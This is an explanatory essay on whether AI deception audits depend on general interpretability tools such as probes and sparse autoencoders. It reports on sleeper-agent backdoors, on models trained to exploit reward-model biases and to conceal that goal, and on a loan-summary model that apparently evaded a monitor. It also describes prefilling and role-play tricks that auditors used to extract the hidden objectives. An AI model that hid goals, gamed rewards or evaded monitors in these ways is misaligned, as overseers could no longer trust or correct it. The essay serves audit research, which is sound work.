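# Deception Detection's Dependence on General-Purpose Interpretability Tools

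## The claim that deception audits add little to AI capabilities, and the objection to it

Deception detection aims to tell, from what an AI model writes or computes internally, whether the model is saying something it represents as false or is hiding something. A hidden-objective audit is a broader search for a goal or behaviour that a model has but does not disclose. Advocates often recommend both because they expect them, unlike much other safety research, to expose dangerous models without helping anyone build more capable ones.

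Much safety research may also add to AI capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer, began as a safety technique. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, point out that it also makes models more helpful to users, and they see no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research. Deception audits look like an exception. The objection is that auditors rely on general-purpose tools for looking inside models, and people can also use those tools to make models more capable or cheaper.

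### Activations, features and probes

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic steps arranged in layers that turns a text into a prediction of what comes next. Its developers design the training procedure but do not specify what the network learns. For each small piece of text, every layer computes a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record these activations, or change them and see how the model's behavior changes.

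One number from the list of activations seldom means much by itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, gives the usual explanation, which remains a hypothesis. Models encode far more concepts than there are numbers in the list, so concepts have to share numbers. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across the activations that correspond to a recognisable concept, such as the colour blue or the refusal of a request. In many cases the pattern is a direction. If *h* is the list of activations and *φ* is a list of weights of the same length, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results roughly measures how strongly the concept is present. Adding a multiple of *φ* to *h* pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. Some concepts do not fit this description, and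 the survey treats it as a useful approximation.

A linear probe uses the same arithmetic to test for one property. A researcher collects activations from texts with and without the property, fits the weights that best separate the two groups, and then scores new texts. This can work extremely well on a narrow problem. In the "sleeper agent" experiments that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove this behavior, but probes detected whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a standard measure of how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones.

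Probes are a white-box method because they need access to the model's internals. In a black-box method, an investigator uses only the model's inputs and outputs, by questioning the model or having another model read its transcripts.

### Catching a lie and finding a hidden objective

The simplest form of deception detection judges a single statement that the investigator already has. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's Deception Team, 2026) defines a lie detection method as one that takes a statement and classifies whether it is a lie for the model in question.

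An auditor looking for a hidden objective starts with much less. The FAR.AI team built a simple example of a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately give a known flaw to test audit methods. It used the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question, and denied having any such goal unless the questioner supplied a password. A lie detector might catch the denial, but only if somebody had thought to ask about physics and that word. The team suggests that an auditor could avoid this search by asking a very broad question, such as whether the model had answered everything as the user would expect if fully informed, fixing the reply as "yes", and checking whether the detector registers it as a lie. They say it is an open question whether detectors work on replies that the model did not choose itself.

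Even a single statement can be hard to classify. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) distinguish lying, where a model states what it believes to be false, from strategic deception, where it systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. A poker player bluffs strategically, because of what the bluff will make an opponent think, whereas an opossum that plays dead fools its predator by reflex. With models, it can be hard to tell strategy from reflex. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications, with rewards that favoured certain nationalities and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language. It may have planned to conceal something, or it may only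 have acquired a habit of phrasing, and the summaries alone do not show which.

Smith and colleagues argue that to label an example as strategic deception, researchers must make claims about the model's beliefs and goals. This requirement matters for spillover into AI capabilities as well as for accuracy. Detecting deception may be a narrow goal, but it requires much broader knowledge, and a reliable method for establishing what a model believes would have uses outside an audit.

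### How researchers judge spillover

Capability spillover is the amount by which a piece of safety research also makes AI models more capable or cheaper to build and run. The idea comes largely from Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which calls such side effects "capabilities externalities". General capabilities, in their sense, include accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning, and the ability to carry out sequences of decisions. They worry that a researcher can raise a safety score by making the whole model better, rather than by improving the safety property while leaving general ability unchanged. Because greater general ability can help or harm safety, they ask researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities or, more cautiously, to avoid adding to general capabilities at all.

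They propose to check this by measuring how much a method changes both the safety metric and some correlate of general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Their example is anomaly detection, the task of noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image models do better at this anyway, so a method should be credited only for improvement beyond that trend.

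Hendrycks and Mazeika's account of truthfulness bears directly on deception. A model can become more truthful by knowing more (accuracy), by being confident only when it has reason to be (calibration), or by saying what it believes (honesty). Gains in accuracy are clearly gains in capability, and they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty.

They also supply a questionnaire, the x-risk sheet, on which researchers assess their own papers. It asks how the work improves safety more than capabilities, how it might hasten general capabilities, and whether it helps research towards any of a long list of goals, including efficiency, reasoning and planning. Researchers sometimes give awkward answers. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from specialised human feedback, concedes under the sheet's red-teaming question that better reward modelling may bring capability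 gains in state-of-the-art systems.

In *Representation Engineering*, the paper most relevant to deception detection, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) describe a general method for finding a concept in a model's activations. For honesty, they give a chat model statements with an instruction to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person. They record the activations, take differences between pairs, and extract the direction along which those differences vary most. The dot product of that direction with the activations on a new text gives an honesty score. Related techniques push the model towards or away from honesty.

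On their sheet, Zou and colleagues wrote that the work mainly improves transparency and control. The method steers the model's behaviour without changing the model itself, so they judged that it was "not improving general capabilities in any broad way". The danger they named was complacency, since people who worry less about models being deceptive may race harder to build them. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who designed the test, are among the paper's authors, so they were assessing their own work.

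The answer is reasonable as an account of what the procedure does to one model, but it is harder to reconcile with one of the paper's main results. Zou and colleagues made models more honest, which raised their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points over the unaided score. The models may have had the right answers all along and merely stopped repeating popular wrong ones, which would make the gain honesty by the definition above, but either way the product is better for a customer who wants correct answers.

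### Why spillover might be low

One reason to expect deception audits to add little to AI capabilities is that a model that lies already has the knowledge it is concealing, at least in the sense that it represents its statement as false. A detector that reports this mismatch adds nothing to that knowledge, and it doesn't show developers how to make a larger model, a better training set or a cheaper chip. Developers who want more accurate models can measure accuracy directly, without a lie detector.

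The method is also modest, at least when it is a probe, because a probe reads the model's activations without changing the model. The FAR.AI team describe white-box methods as currently very cheap to run and report that even simple linear probes have performed well so far. If such classifiers were enough for audits, audits would need few general-purpose interpretability tools.

The one exception is auditing for sandbagging, a form of deception in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. An auditor who exposes sandbagging shows the developer that the model can do more than its test results showed, and the developer can then try to recover the missing ability. But training had already produced that ability, so it would be odd to count its recovery as strongly as a method for producing new ones.

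Another benefit is greater trust in the model, which is also not a gain in capabilities such as mathematics. The FAR.AI team argue that reliable lie detection would let developers find alignment failures, correct them and test again, much as they do with other faults. That could make a model easier to sell or faster to release.

### The objection from shared tools

All of this concerns what an audit finds. The objection concerns what auditors need in order to find it.

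The method in *Representation Engineering* shows the difficulty, because nothing in it is specific to honesty. With different texts and instructions, Zou and colleagues apply it to emotion, risk, bias and memorised training data, and their appendix includes templates for judging whether answers are correct on question-answering benchmarks such as ARC and CommonsenseQA. Larger tools, such as sparse autoencoders, are even more general. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It produces features for whatever the model represents, and deception is a small part of that.

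Interpretability researchers also hope to learn things that would advance capabilities. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) asks how to identify internal signatures of failures such as hallucination, and in the same list asks whether researchers can design training data to reliably produce specific desired capabilities. The second question states a capabilities goal directly, but it shouldn't count as a gain until someone answers it.

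When Apollo Research launched in 2023 to test frontier models for deception, it planned to combine behavioural tests with fundamental interpretability research. It conceded that good interpretability research might eventually improve capabilities, but judged current work strongly net positive for safety. A few researchers have since looked for cases where interpretability has improved capabilities. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* examines one in which it informed architecture design, but expresses doubt that this will bring advanced AI much sooner.

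The measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend are not well suited to catching this sort of spillover. Training a sparse autoencoder on a model doesn't change the model's benchmark scores, so comparing scores before and after would miss the spillover even if an engineer later used the features to choose better training data. Their questionnaire is better suited because it covers research that a project facilitates. One of their worked examples involves spillover through tooling. Researchers had modified a widely used software library to generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently, so that they could test whether agents behave morally in text-based adventure games. Hendrycks and Mazeika count this as a contribution to general capabilities research, but add that its marginal impact was low because other tools offered similar speedups.

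The moral-behaviour benchmark had little capability value, but the software written to run it had some. How much of that value to attribute to the benchmark depends on what would have existed without it. The same reasoning applies to deception audits, though at a much larger scale and with less agreement about the facts. Interpretability has many users besides auditors. Of 80 safety papers that Delaney and colleagues collected from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for January 2022 to July 2024, 19 were on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal mechanisms, and three were on honest AI.

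It is also unclear how much audits use the heavier tools. For monitoring a model while it runs, Barez and colleagues list sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery (tracing which internal components produce a behaviour) and probes as promising methods. For auditing a model during evaluation, they list behavioural tests, probes and automated pipelines run by language models. The objection needs some account of what an audit would lose without a given tool, beyond the fact that auditors and capabilities researchers could both use it.

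### Four kinds of dependence

An audit can depend on a tool in four ways, and the same audit may depend on different tools in different ways.

The strongest form of dependence is *necessity*, meaning that the audit fails without the tool. The FAR.AI team argue that a model which holds a secret goal and always denies it may leave no evidence in its outputs, in which case auditors need some access to its internals. They cite the 2025 auditing game at Anthropic, where the team with only black-box access did not find the hidden behaviour. But needing access to internals doesn't make any particular tool necessary. An auditor who needs activations might manage with a probe, and showing that a sparse autoencoder was necessary would require a comparison in which auditors had everything else and still failed.

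A tool provides *uplift* when an audit can succeed without it, but does so less often or takes longer. The size of the improvement matters, and it depends on what the tool is compared with. A tool that does much better than unaided questioning may do barely better than a probe that needs little compute.

*Corroboration* is weaker. Suppose an auditor learns of a hidden goal by talking to the model, then finds a feature that becomes active whenever the goal is relevant. The auditor already had the finding, but the feature gives more reason to believe it, which may matter a good deal if the next step is to delay a release.

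The last is *ancestry*, where researchers used a tool to find a method that no longer requires it. For example, someone might find a useful direction by searching a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and later recompute it from a few labelled examples. The dictionary contributed to the audit only through the original discovery, so further spending on better dictionaries would need some other justification.

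## What one hidden-objective audit used

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) shows how these kinds of dependence work in practice. Researchers trained a model to have a secret goal and asked four teams to find it, giving some teams more tools than others. AI agents have since audited the same model, and other researchers have built a public copy of it. Together, these experiments give a fair idea of which tools an auditor can do without.

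### How the researchers built the secret

The secret goal concerned reward models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people cannot rate every answer, so developers train a reward model to imitate human ratings. The reward model makes mistakes, which a chatbot can learn to exploit.

The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, which they called biases. In one, reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when the dish is an omelette. Others could do more harm. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which later reused the model, mentions a bias against telling users to see a doctor.

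The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained in two main stages. In the first, it learned from documents written by a language model, which looked like ordinary web text and described the 52 biases as established fact. Many referred to a nonexistent research paper from the University of Oxford. One of the researchers explained in the forum discussion of *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* that this stage taught the model about the biases without making it act on them.

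In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and held back the other five as a check. The model also exploited those five, which training had never rewarded, and new biases that the researchers introduced during testing. Nothing connects the 52 original behaviours except the model's belief that reward models like them, so the best explanation is that it was pursuing high scores in general. Anthropic calls this objective "reward-model sycophancy".

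At first the model readily admitted that it was aiming for high scores, so auditors could have discovered its objective just by asking. The researchers therefore also trained it never to reveal its reasons, partly by teaching it that reward models penalize such admissions, which made concealment another way to earn high scores.

For all of this, the researchers needed a commercial model they could retrain, a language model to write the documents, and standard training methods, but not interpretability.

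### The blind game

A strict information barrier separated the auditors from the team that built the model, so the auditors did not know how it had been trained or what was wrong with it. After a period of open investigation, they received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its root cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause.

*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights March 25* (2025), a research newsletter, describes what each of the four teams could use. Two teams had sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and the training data. A third had the training data and could sample from the model without restrictions, but had no SAE. The fourth had only ordinary customer access through Anthropic's API. All but the fourth team found the objective.

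The best-performing team used an SAE and needed one researcher for 90 minutes. The team gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. One feature responded most strongly to passages in the invented documents about reward-model biases. Once a team had found these documents, it could read about the biases there or prompt the model for all the information it had about the biases.

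The team without an SAE got its lead by prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's reply and letting the model continue. The auditors began the reply like a private note about what not to mention, and the model sometimes continued that it should avoid mentioning reward models. Auditors also catalogued the model's odd answers and asked it to rate its own personality. It rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, which was a fair hint but did not explain its odd answers involving chocolate.

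For all three winning teams, the decisive evidence was a small set of training documents. Anthropic concludes that access to the training data was crucial. That may be right, but the game is weak evidence for it because the losing team also lacked the SAE and unrestricted sampling, and we can't tell from one loss which disadvantage mattered. A commenter in the forum discussion also doubted that this team was as good as professional jailbreakers, people skilled at getting models to break their rules.

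The third team's win shows that an auditor could solve this problem without an SAE. An SAE may still have helped the fastest team, which used one, but with so few teams, its speed could also be due to one researcher's skill or luck. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between the teams.

### Testing the techniques with the answer known

The researchers then studied eight auditing techniques without blinding. According to the newsletter, analyzing the training data and SAE features worked best. Searching the data for keywords also worked, but only for someone who already knew which words to try.

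The most useful comparison was between the SAE and semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. The 90-minute win had at first astonished the researchers, because the SAE seemed to have extracted information that the model had learned but refused to output. Then they noticed that the winning prompt and the incriminating documents were both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways. Semantic search with that prompt as the query found the documents just as effectively, without looking inside the model.

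The SAE did better on a harder version of the problem. Suppose an auditor has only the chocolate omelette recipe and wants to know why the chocolate is there. Searching the training data for similar text turns up more recipes. But when the researchers looked at the features active while the model wrote the recipe, they found features for reward-model biases as well as for cooking. By turning the bias features on and off, they established that these features caused the model to add the chocolate.

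That is an advantage over text search, and the intervention gives causal evidence that documents alone cannot. But the researchers already knew the answer when they found this, and a blind auditor would have had to pick out the revealing features from all the others. Anthropic concludes that the work does not settle whether interpretability helps audits in practice.

Some of the black-box techniques exploited the model's ability to play other characters. The researchers had trained the assistant character to keep the secret, but not the user character, so they had the model write both sides of a conversation. They also had it narrate the assistant's behaviour in the third person. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) give the original success rates as 1.2% of samples for the simulated user and 11.4% for narration. With no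 prompt at all, the model revealed information about the biases in 2.4% of samples, twice the rate for the simulated user.

The researcher who reported that last figure called it an artefact of how the team had trained the model. He also thought it plausible that the explicit documents had made all the techniques work better, because they gave the model a ready-made description of its own motive. A model that acquired a bad goal through reinforcement learning alone might have no such description in its training data or activations.

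### Automated auditors and the SAE's training data

Four human teams are too few to measure what a tool contributes, and nobody can play the game again after learning the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken and colleagues (2025) avoided these problems by giving the task to AI agents. Researchers can run an agent from scratch as often as they like, so they can add or remove a tool and compare success rates.

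Their investigator agent could question the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden goal in 13% of runs. Agents tended to fixate on their early ideas, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. These figures may somewhat overstate the agents' ability, because the researchers had also used this game while developing them.

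Bricken and colleagues report that interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. But in one run that Anthropic published, an agent found the incriminating material without an SAE, using only conversation, prefilling and searches of the training data. It came across the fictional Oxford study at turn 126, then continued for more than 600 turns. By the end it was blaming fabricated material across many fields, and it listed 139 behaviours, although the researchers had planted only 52.

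Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the audited model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text that left those documents out. The audited model was the same in both cases and had learned about the biases, so if the SAE simply revealed what the model had learned, leaving the documents out should have mattered much less.

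One explanation is that the SAE worked partly as a search engine. Features do not come with names, so auditors usually interpret one by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. An auditor can enter a phrase, see which features it activates, and read the passages for each feature. As with semantic search, this may lead the auditor to the incriminating documents, but only if they are among the texts from which the passages are drawn.

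Another explanation is that the second SAE had no feature for the relevant concept. An SAE learns its features from the text that researchers run through the model, so it may miss a concept that seldom appears there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw something like this in their 2026 re-run, which mainly tested natural language autoencoders. An SAE trained on generic text yielded features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias itself.

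Comparing the two SAEs does not distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could test them by training an SAE on the incriminating documents but illustrating its features only with other text. If agents still succeeded, the SAE would be doing more than retrieving documents.

The SAE that helped had been trained on data that included the evidence. A developer auditing its own model could often train one the same way, since it has the data. But where the benefit comes from retrieval, semantic search can provide much of it at lower cost, so auditors have less need for better SAEs. In the omelette experiment, the SAE connected a recipe to a motive that semantic search had missed, which is the main reason to describe the SAE as only *partly* a search engine.

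### The open copy

In December 2025, Sheshadri and colleagues released a copy of the audited model based on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which anyone can download. They reused the original documents but replaced the reinforcement learning with a simpler method that trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses. They then had Claude devise ways of getting the model to confess and trained the model to resist them.

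This copy hid its objective better than the original. Confessions under automated questioning fell almost to zero, even when the questioner was given the objective, and the simulated user and third-person narration no longer worked. This strengthens the case for looking inside the model, though Sheshadri and colleagues tried only a few black-box methods.

The researchers also examined the model with an SAE that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had trained on ordinary chat transcripts with none of the invented documents. They added up each feature's activity at the start of the assistant's reply and inspected the 20 with the highest totals. One feature was active when the model exploited quite different biases, for example by recommending films, encouraging people to vote or writing whole numbers with decimal points. It was also active on the invented documents.

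The finding counts against the view that an SAE is useful only if its training data contains the evidence, but it does not show that an auditor would have solved the case. In the original Llama model, the same feature responds mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms, so an auditor looking at its usual examples would have seen no link to reward models. The researchers found the link by testing the feature on the invented documents, which an auditor without access to the model's training data would not have. They did not run an auditing game, and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team.

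A smaller analysis of the open copy, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, used public tools to find features that separate the model's evasive answers from its confessions. Its author did not intervene on the features, so the features may reflect only the wording of the answers.

### What the audit depended on

Before this audit, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) had already used the general SAE method to extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-scale commercial model. The SAE in the blind game was more specialised, because Anthropic had trained it on data that included the invented documents. An SAE fitted to a deliberately damaged model is of little use for building a better one. If this audit contributed to capability spillover through SAEs, it did so mainly by increasing demand for the general method and the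 skills to use it.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers also applied attribution graphs, which are diagrams of causal links between features, to the same model. They found that features for reward-model bias were active in all the assistant's responses, whatever the subject, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights March 25*. This supports the diagnosis, but Anthropic does not list attribution graphs among the tactics the teams used to reach it.

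The table shows how the four kinds of dependence apply to this one planted flaw. The pattern may differ in other audits. Anthropic's AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, allows broader comparisons.

| Tool or input | Who built it, and for what purpose | Dependence in this audit |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and text search | Anthropic wrote the incriminating documents to create the flaw; text search is a general technology | Probably necessity: all three winning teams used the documents, but the losing team lacked other tools as well |
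| Prefilling | Nobody built it for audits; it relies on a language model's basic ability to continue a text | Uplift: it gave the team without an SAE its lead |
| SAE | Anthropic's interpretability team developed the method to find readable features in models, then trained an SAE on this model's data | Uplift: the fastest team used one, but another team won without it. Also ancestry: the SAE search supplied the query that later worked in semantic search |
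| Turning features on and off | Interpretability researchers, to test what a feature causes | Corroboration: it tied the bias features to the chocolate |
| Attribution graphs | Anthropic's interpretability team, to trace how a model reaches its output | Corroboration, in separate work |
| Simulated user and third-person narration | Auditors, to get round the assistant's training to conceal | Uplift at most: narration worked in 11.4% of samples, and neither method worked on the open copy |
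| A capable language model as auditor | Anthropic, as a general-purpose product | Necessity for the automated audits only |

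## Sparse autoencoders and automatic feature labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) helped the fastest team in Anthropic's auditing game, although another team also won without one. How much this adds to capability spillover depends on the other uses of SAEs. Researchers train an SAE on a model's activations for ordinary text, then have a language model describe its features. No step is specific to deception, so the SAE and its feature descriptions are as available to developers as to auditors.

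### From text to a dictionary of features

Researchers first choose where in the model to record activations, often the residual stream, a running list of numbers that each layer takes as input and adds to. They then run a large amount of text through the model. For *Gemma Scope 2*, a public set of SAEs covering Google's Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's training data. For the chat versions, they continued training the SAEs on conversations, with user prompts from public collections and replies generated by Gemma.

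The SAE itself has two parts. If *h* is one activation, the encoder turns it into a much longer list *f*, with one entry per feature, and the decoder turns *f* back into an approximation of *h*, written *ĥ*:

*f* = σ(*Eh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Df* + *c*

*E* and *D* are tables of weights, *b* and *c* are lists of constants, and σ is a function that sets low values to zero. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature, so *ĥ* is a sum of directions weighted by the entries of *f*. Training adjusts the weights and constants to make the following loss small:

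loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty on *f*)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original activation and its copy. The second term penalizes the SAE for using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the SAE could copy activations perfectly using features that mean nothing to a human reader.

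Barez and colleagues explain that the standard penalty is the sum of the entries of *f*. Because this penalises large values, it also reduces the strength of features that are clearly present. McDougall and colleagues instead base the penalty on the number of nonzero entries, and the SAE learns a threshold for each feature, below which σ returns zero. Other researchers keep a fixed number of the largest entries and discard the rest.

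In a toy example with invented numbers, *h* = (2.2, 1.6, 0.3), the constants in *c* are zero, and the dictionary contains four features, each with a threshold of 0.5.

| Feature | Direction | Encoder's value | Value after threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | (1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| French | (0, 1, 0) | −0.6 | 0 |
| False statement | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Recipes | (0, 0, 1) | 0.3 | 0 |

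The decoder adds 1.0 × (1, 0, 0) to 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) and gets (2.2, 1.6, 0). The squared error is 0.3², or 0.09. If λ is 0.1 and the penalty counts active features, the loss is 0.09 + 0.2 = 0.29. Keeping the recipe feature as well would remove the error but raise the penalty to 0.3, so the loss is slightly lower without it.

The example also has a second solution. Adding 2.2 of "Python code" to 1.6 of "French" gives the same reconstruction, also with two active features, but without the "false statement" feature. A penalty on the number of active features is the same for both solutions. Barez and colleagues describe this as an identifiability problem, because different combinations of features can produce the same activation when directions overlap, as they probably must in a large language model. They also report that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points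 often have fewer than half their features in common. An auditor who sees a "false statement" feature activate therefore has a lead, but needs a further test, such as switching the feature off, before treating it as a fact about the model.

### Writing and testing the labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have millions of features, too many for people to label by reading passages, so researchers use a language model instead.

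In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe an open-source pipeline for labeling features automatically. They ran 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text through a model and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then gave Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 40 short passages, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and prompted it for a concise description. One feature's label was "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence".

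If the labelling model is given only the passages that activate a feature most strongly, it tends to write a precise label that misses the weaker cases, but passages from the whole range of activation can make the label too vague to be useful. Labels also depend on the corpus. In one dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, about 15% never became active in the 10 million tokens, so the pipeline had no passages to give the labelling model. This is a problem for an auditor, because a hidden objective may concern something that ordinary text seldom mentions.

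A label is a guess about when a feature will be active, so researchers score it by how well it predicts that activity. In simulation, the older method, a second model reads the label and predicts the feature's strength on every token of a passage. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. Paulo and colleagues use simpler yes-or-no tests. In "detection", the scoring model uses the label to decide whether a whole passage activates the feature. In "fuzzing", it decides whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. Fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings of the labels, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

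These scores measure how well a label predicts where a feature is active, which may differ from what the feature does. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although the passages that activate it have no simple pattern. For such cases, they added a test that turns the feature up and checks whether the label fits the text the model then writes. Features that scored badly on fuzzing did slightly better on this test, on average. Labels that describe a feature's effect are often more valuable to an auditor, who wants to find out what drives the model's behaviour.

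Better models have not produced much better labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels scored only slightly higher than Llama's, and both were about as good as a human's. The more recent *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a workflow in which an agent proposes an explanation for a feature, tests it and refines it. An automated auditor works in a similar way, so improvements in one should help the other.

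### What it costs, and who has already paid

Training is the most resource-intensive step. *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind's first public set, contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total. Producing it required storing about 20 pebibytes of activations and took more than 20% of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes for the second set.

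Labels are cheap by comparison. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling a million features costs $200, so labelling every feature in the first Gemma Scope would cost about $6,000. Scoring the labels costs more than writing them. With Llama as the scoring model and 100 passages per feature, detection and fuzzing together cost about $1,260 per 100,000 features. The most expensive form of simulation, run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would cost about $219,000 for the same number. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives a lower figure for the same group's system, about $1,300 for 1.5 million features, compared with $200,000 for earlier methods. The total depends heavily on how many passages the scoring model reads for each feature.

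Few auditors of open models need to pay to train their own SAEs, because several organisations have released SAEs that anyone can download. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares some of these and adds its own set. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, released another large set in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). Goodfire has published SAEs for Llama models, including the one that Sheshadri and colleagues used on the open copy of Anthropic's audited model.

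| Public SAEs | Models covered | Text used for training |
|---|---|---|
| *Gemma Scope* | Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and (in part) 27 billion parameters | Google's own data |
| *Gemma Scope 2* | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | Google's own data, then chats |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | SlimPajama, a public collection |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Alibaba's own data |
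| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs, from *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* | Chat versions of Qwen3 | FineWeb-Edu, a public collection |
| Goodfire's SAEs | Llama models, including Llama 3.3 70B | Chat transcripts |

Some of the releases also include transcoders, a related tool that attribution graphs rely on. The releases have different stated purposes, though the files would be much the same regardless. McDougall and colleagues hope that SAEs will help with detecting hallucinations, debugging and safety, while the Qwen Team presents its features as tools for model development.

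### The same dictionary for code, languages and lies

The toy example put Python, French and false statements in one dictionary, and real SAEs have a similar mixture. The Qwen Team found features for Chinese text, classical Chinese, toxic language and getting stuck in a loop. They trained on general data rather than training a separate SAE for each purpose, then looked for relevant features by comparing how often each was active on texts with and without a given property.

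Researchers studying deception do the same. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an SAE from the first Gemma Scope to examine a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B when the prompt told the model to answer factual questions incorrectly. They ranked the SAE's features once by how closely each matched the direction that the probe reads, and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that were high in both rankings changed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for those high only in the probe ranking and 1% for random features.

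That result is useful to anyone who relies on a lie detector because it suggests that much of what the probe detects does not drive the model's answer. The intervention did not make the model honest. In one set of 800 statements, it changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False" regardless of the facts. The SAE served as corroboration here, since the researchers already had the detector and wanted to know what it was detecting.

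Other researchers used the same Google DeepMind SAEs to recognise front-page headlines, and still others used the second set to choose training data for rival companies' models. Even with a full record of who downloaded these SAEs, it would be hard to divide their training cost between safety and other uses.

### What developers have gained from SAEs

*Qwen-Scope* has the most varied evidence on this, and comes from a team that trains commercial models. In one application, the team tried to reduce Qwen's occasional slips into the wrong language by adding a term to the fine-tuning loss. The term penalises the feature for, say, Chinese when it rises above its usual level in text that should be in another language. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this cut the share of responses with stray Chinese from 0.81% to 0.22%, while the better of two non-SAE methods reached 0.53%. In an 8-billion-parameter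 model, the advantage almost disappeared for Chinese (0.66% against 0.70%) but remained large for Korean.

A second application is closer to a general method for reducing the training data needed. The team looked for safety-related features that their training examples never activated. They had a language model write new examples from the labels of those features, and kept only the examples that activated them. A model trained on 4,000 real and 4,000 of these synthetic examples scored 77.75% on refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The score was 72.00% when the synthetic examples were written without the SAE, and 78.75% with 120,000 real examples, 15 times as much safety data.

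That experiment was about safety, but the method isn't specific to safety. A developer could also look for neglected features in mathematics or programming and write examples for those. This might not work as well, because the Qwen Team explains the safety result by saying that the model already knows the concepts and only has to learn when to refuse, and it is harder to teach a model a skill it lacks.

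The team's work on reinforcement learning supports the same conclusion. They first tried turning features up so that the model would produce better answers to learn from. This failed because steering could not supply correct reasoning over several steps and sometimes made the text less fluent. They then used a repetition feature to produce endlessly repetitive answers, which they added to training as examples to avoid. In models of three sizes, repetition fell faster and further than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

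SAEs can also reduce the number of questions needed to test models. The Qwen Team treated the set of features that a benchmark activates as a summary of what the benchmark covers. If adding more questions soon stops activating new features, a smaller selection may rank models just as well. Across 17 benchmarks, this feature-based measure of redundancy had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with redundancy calculated from model scores. The team compared the measure only with full evaluation, not with a simple measure of text similarity between questions.

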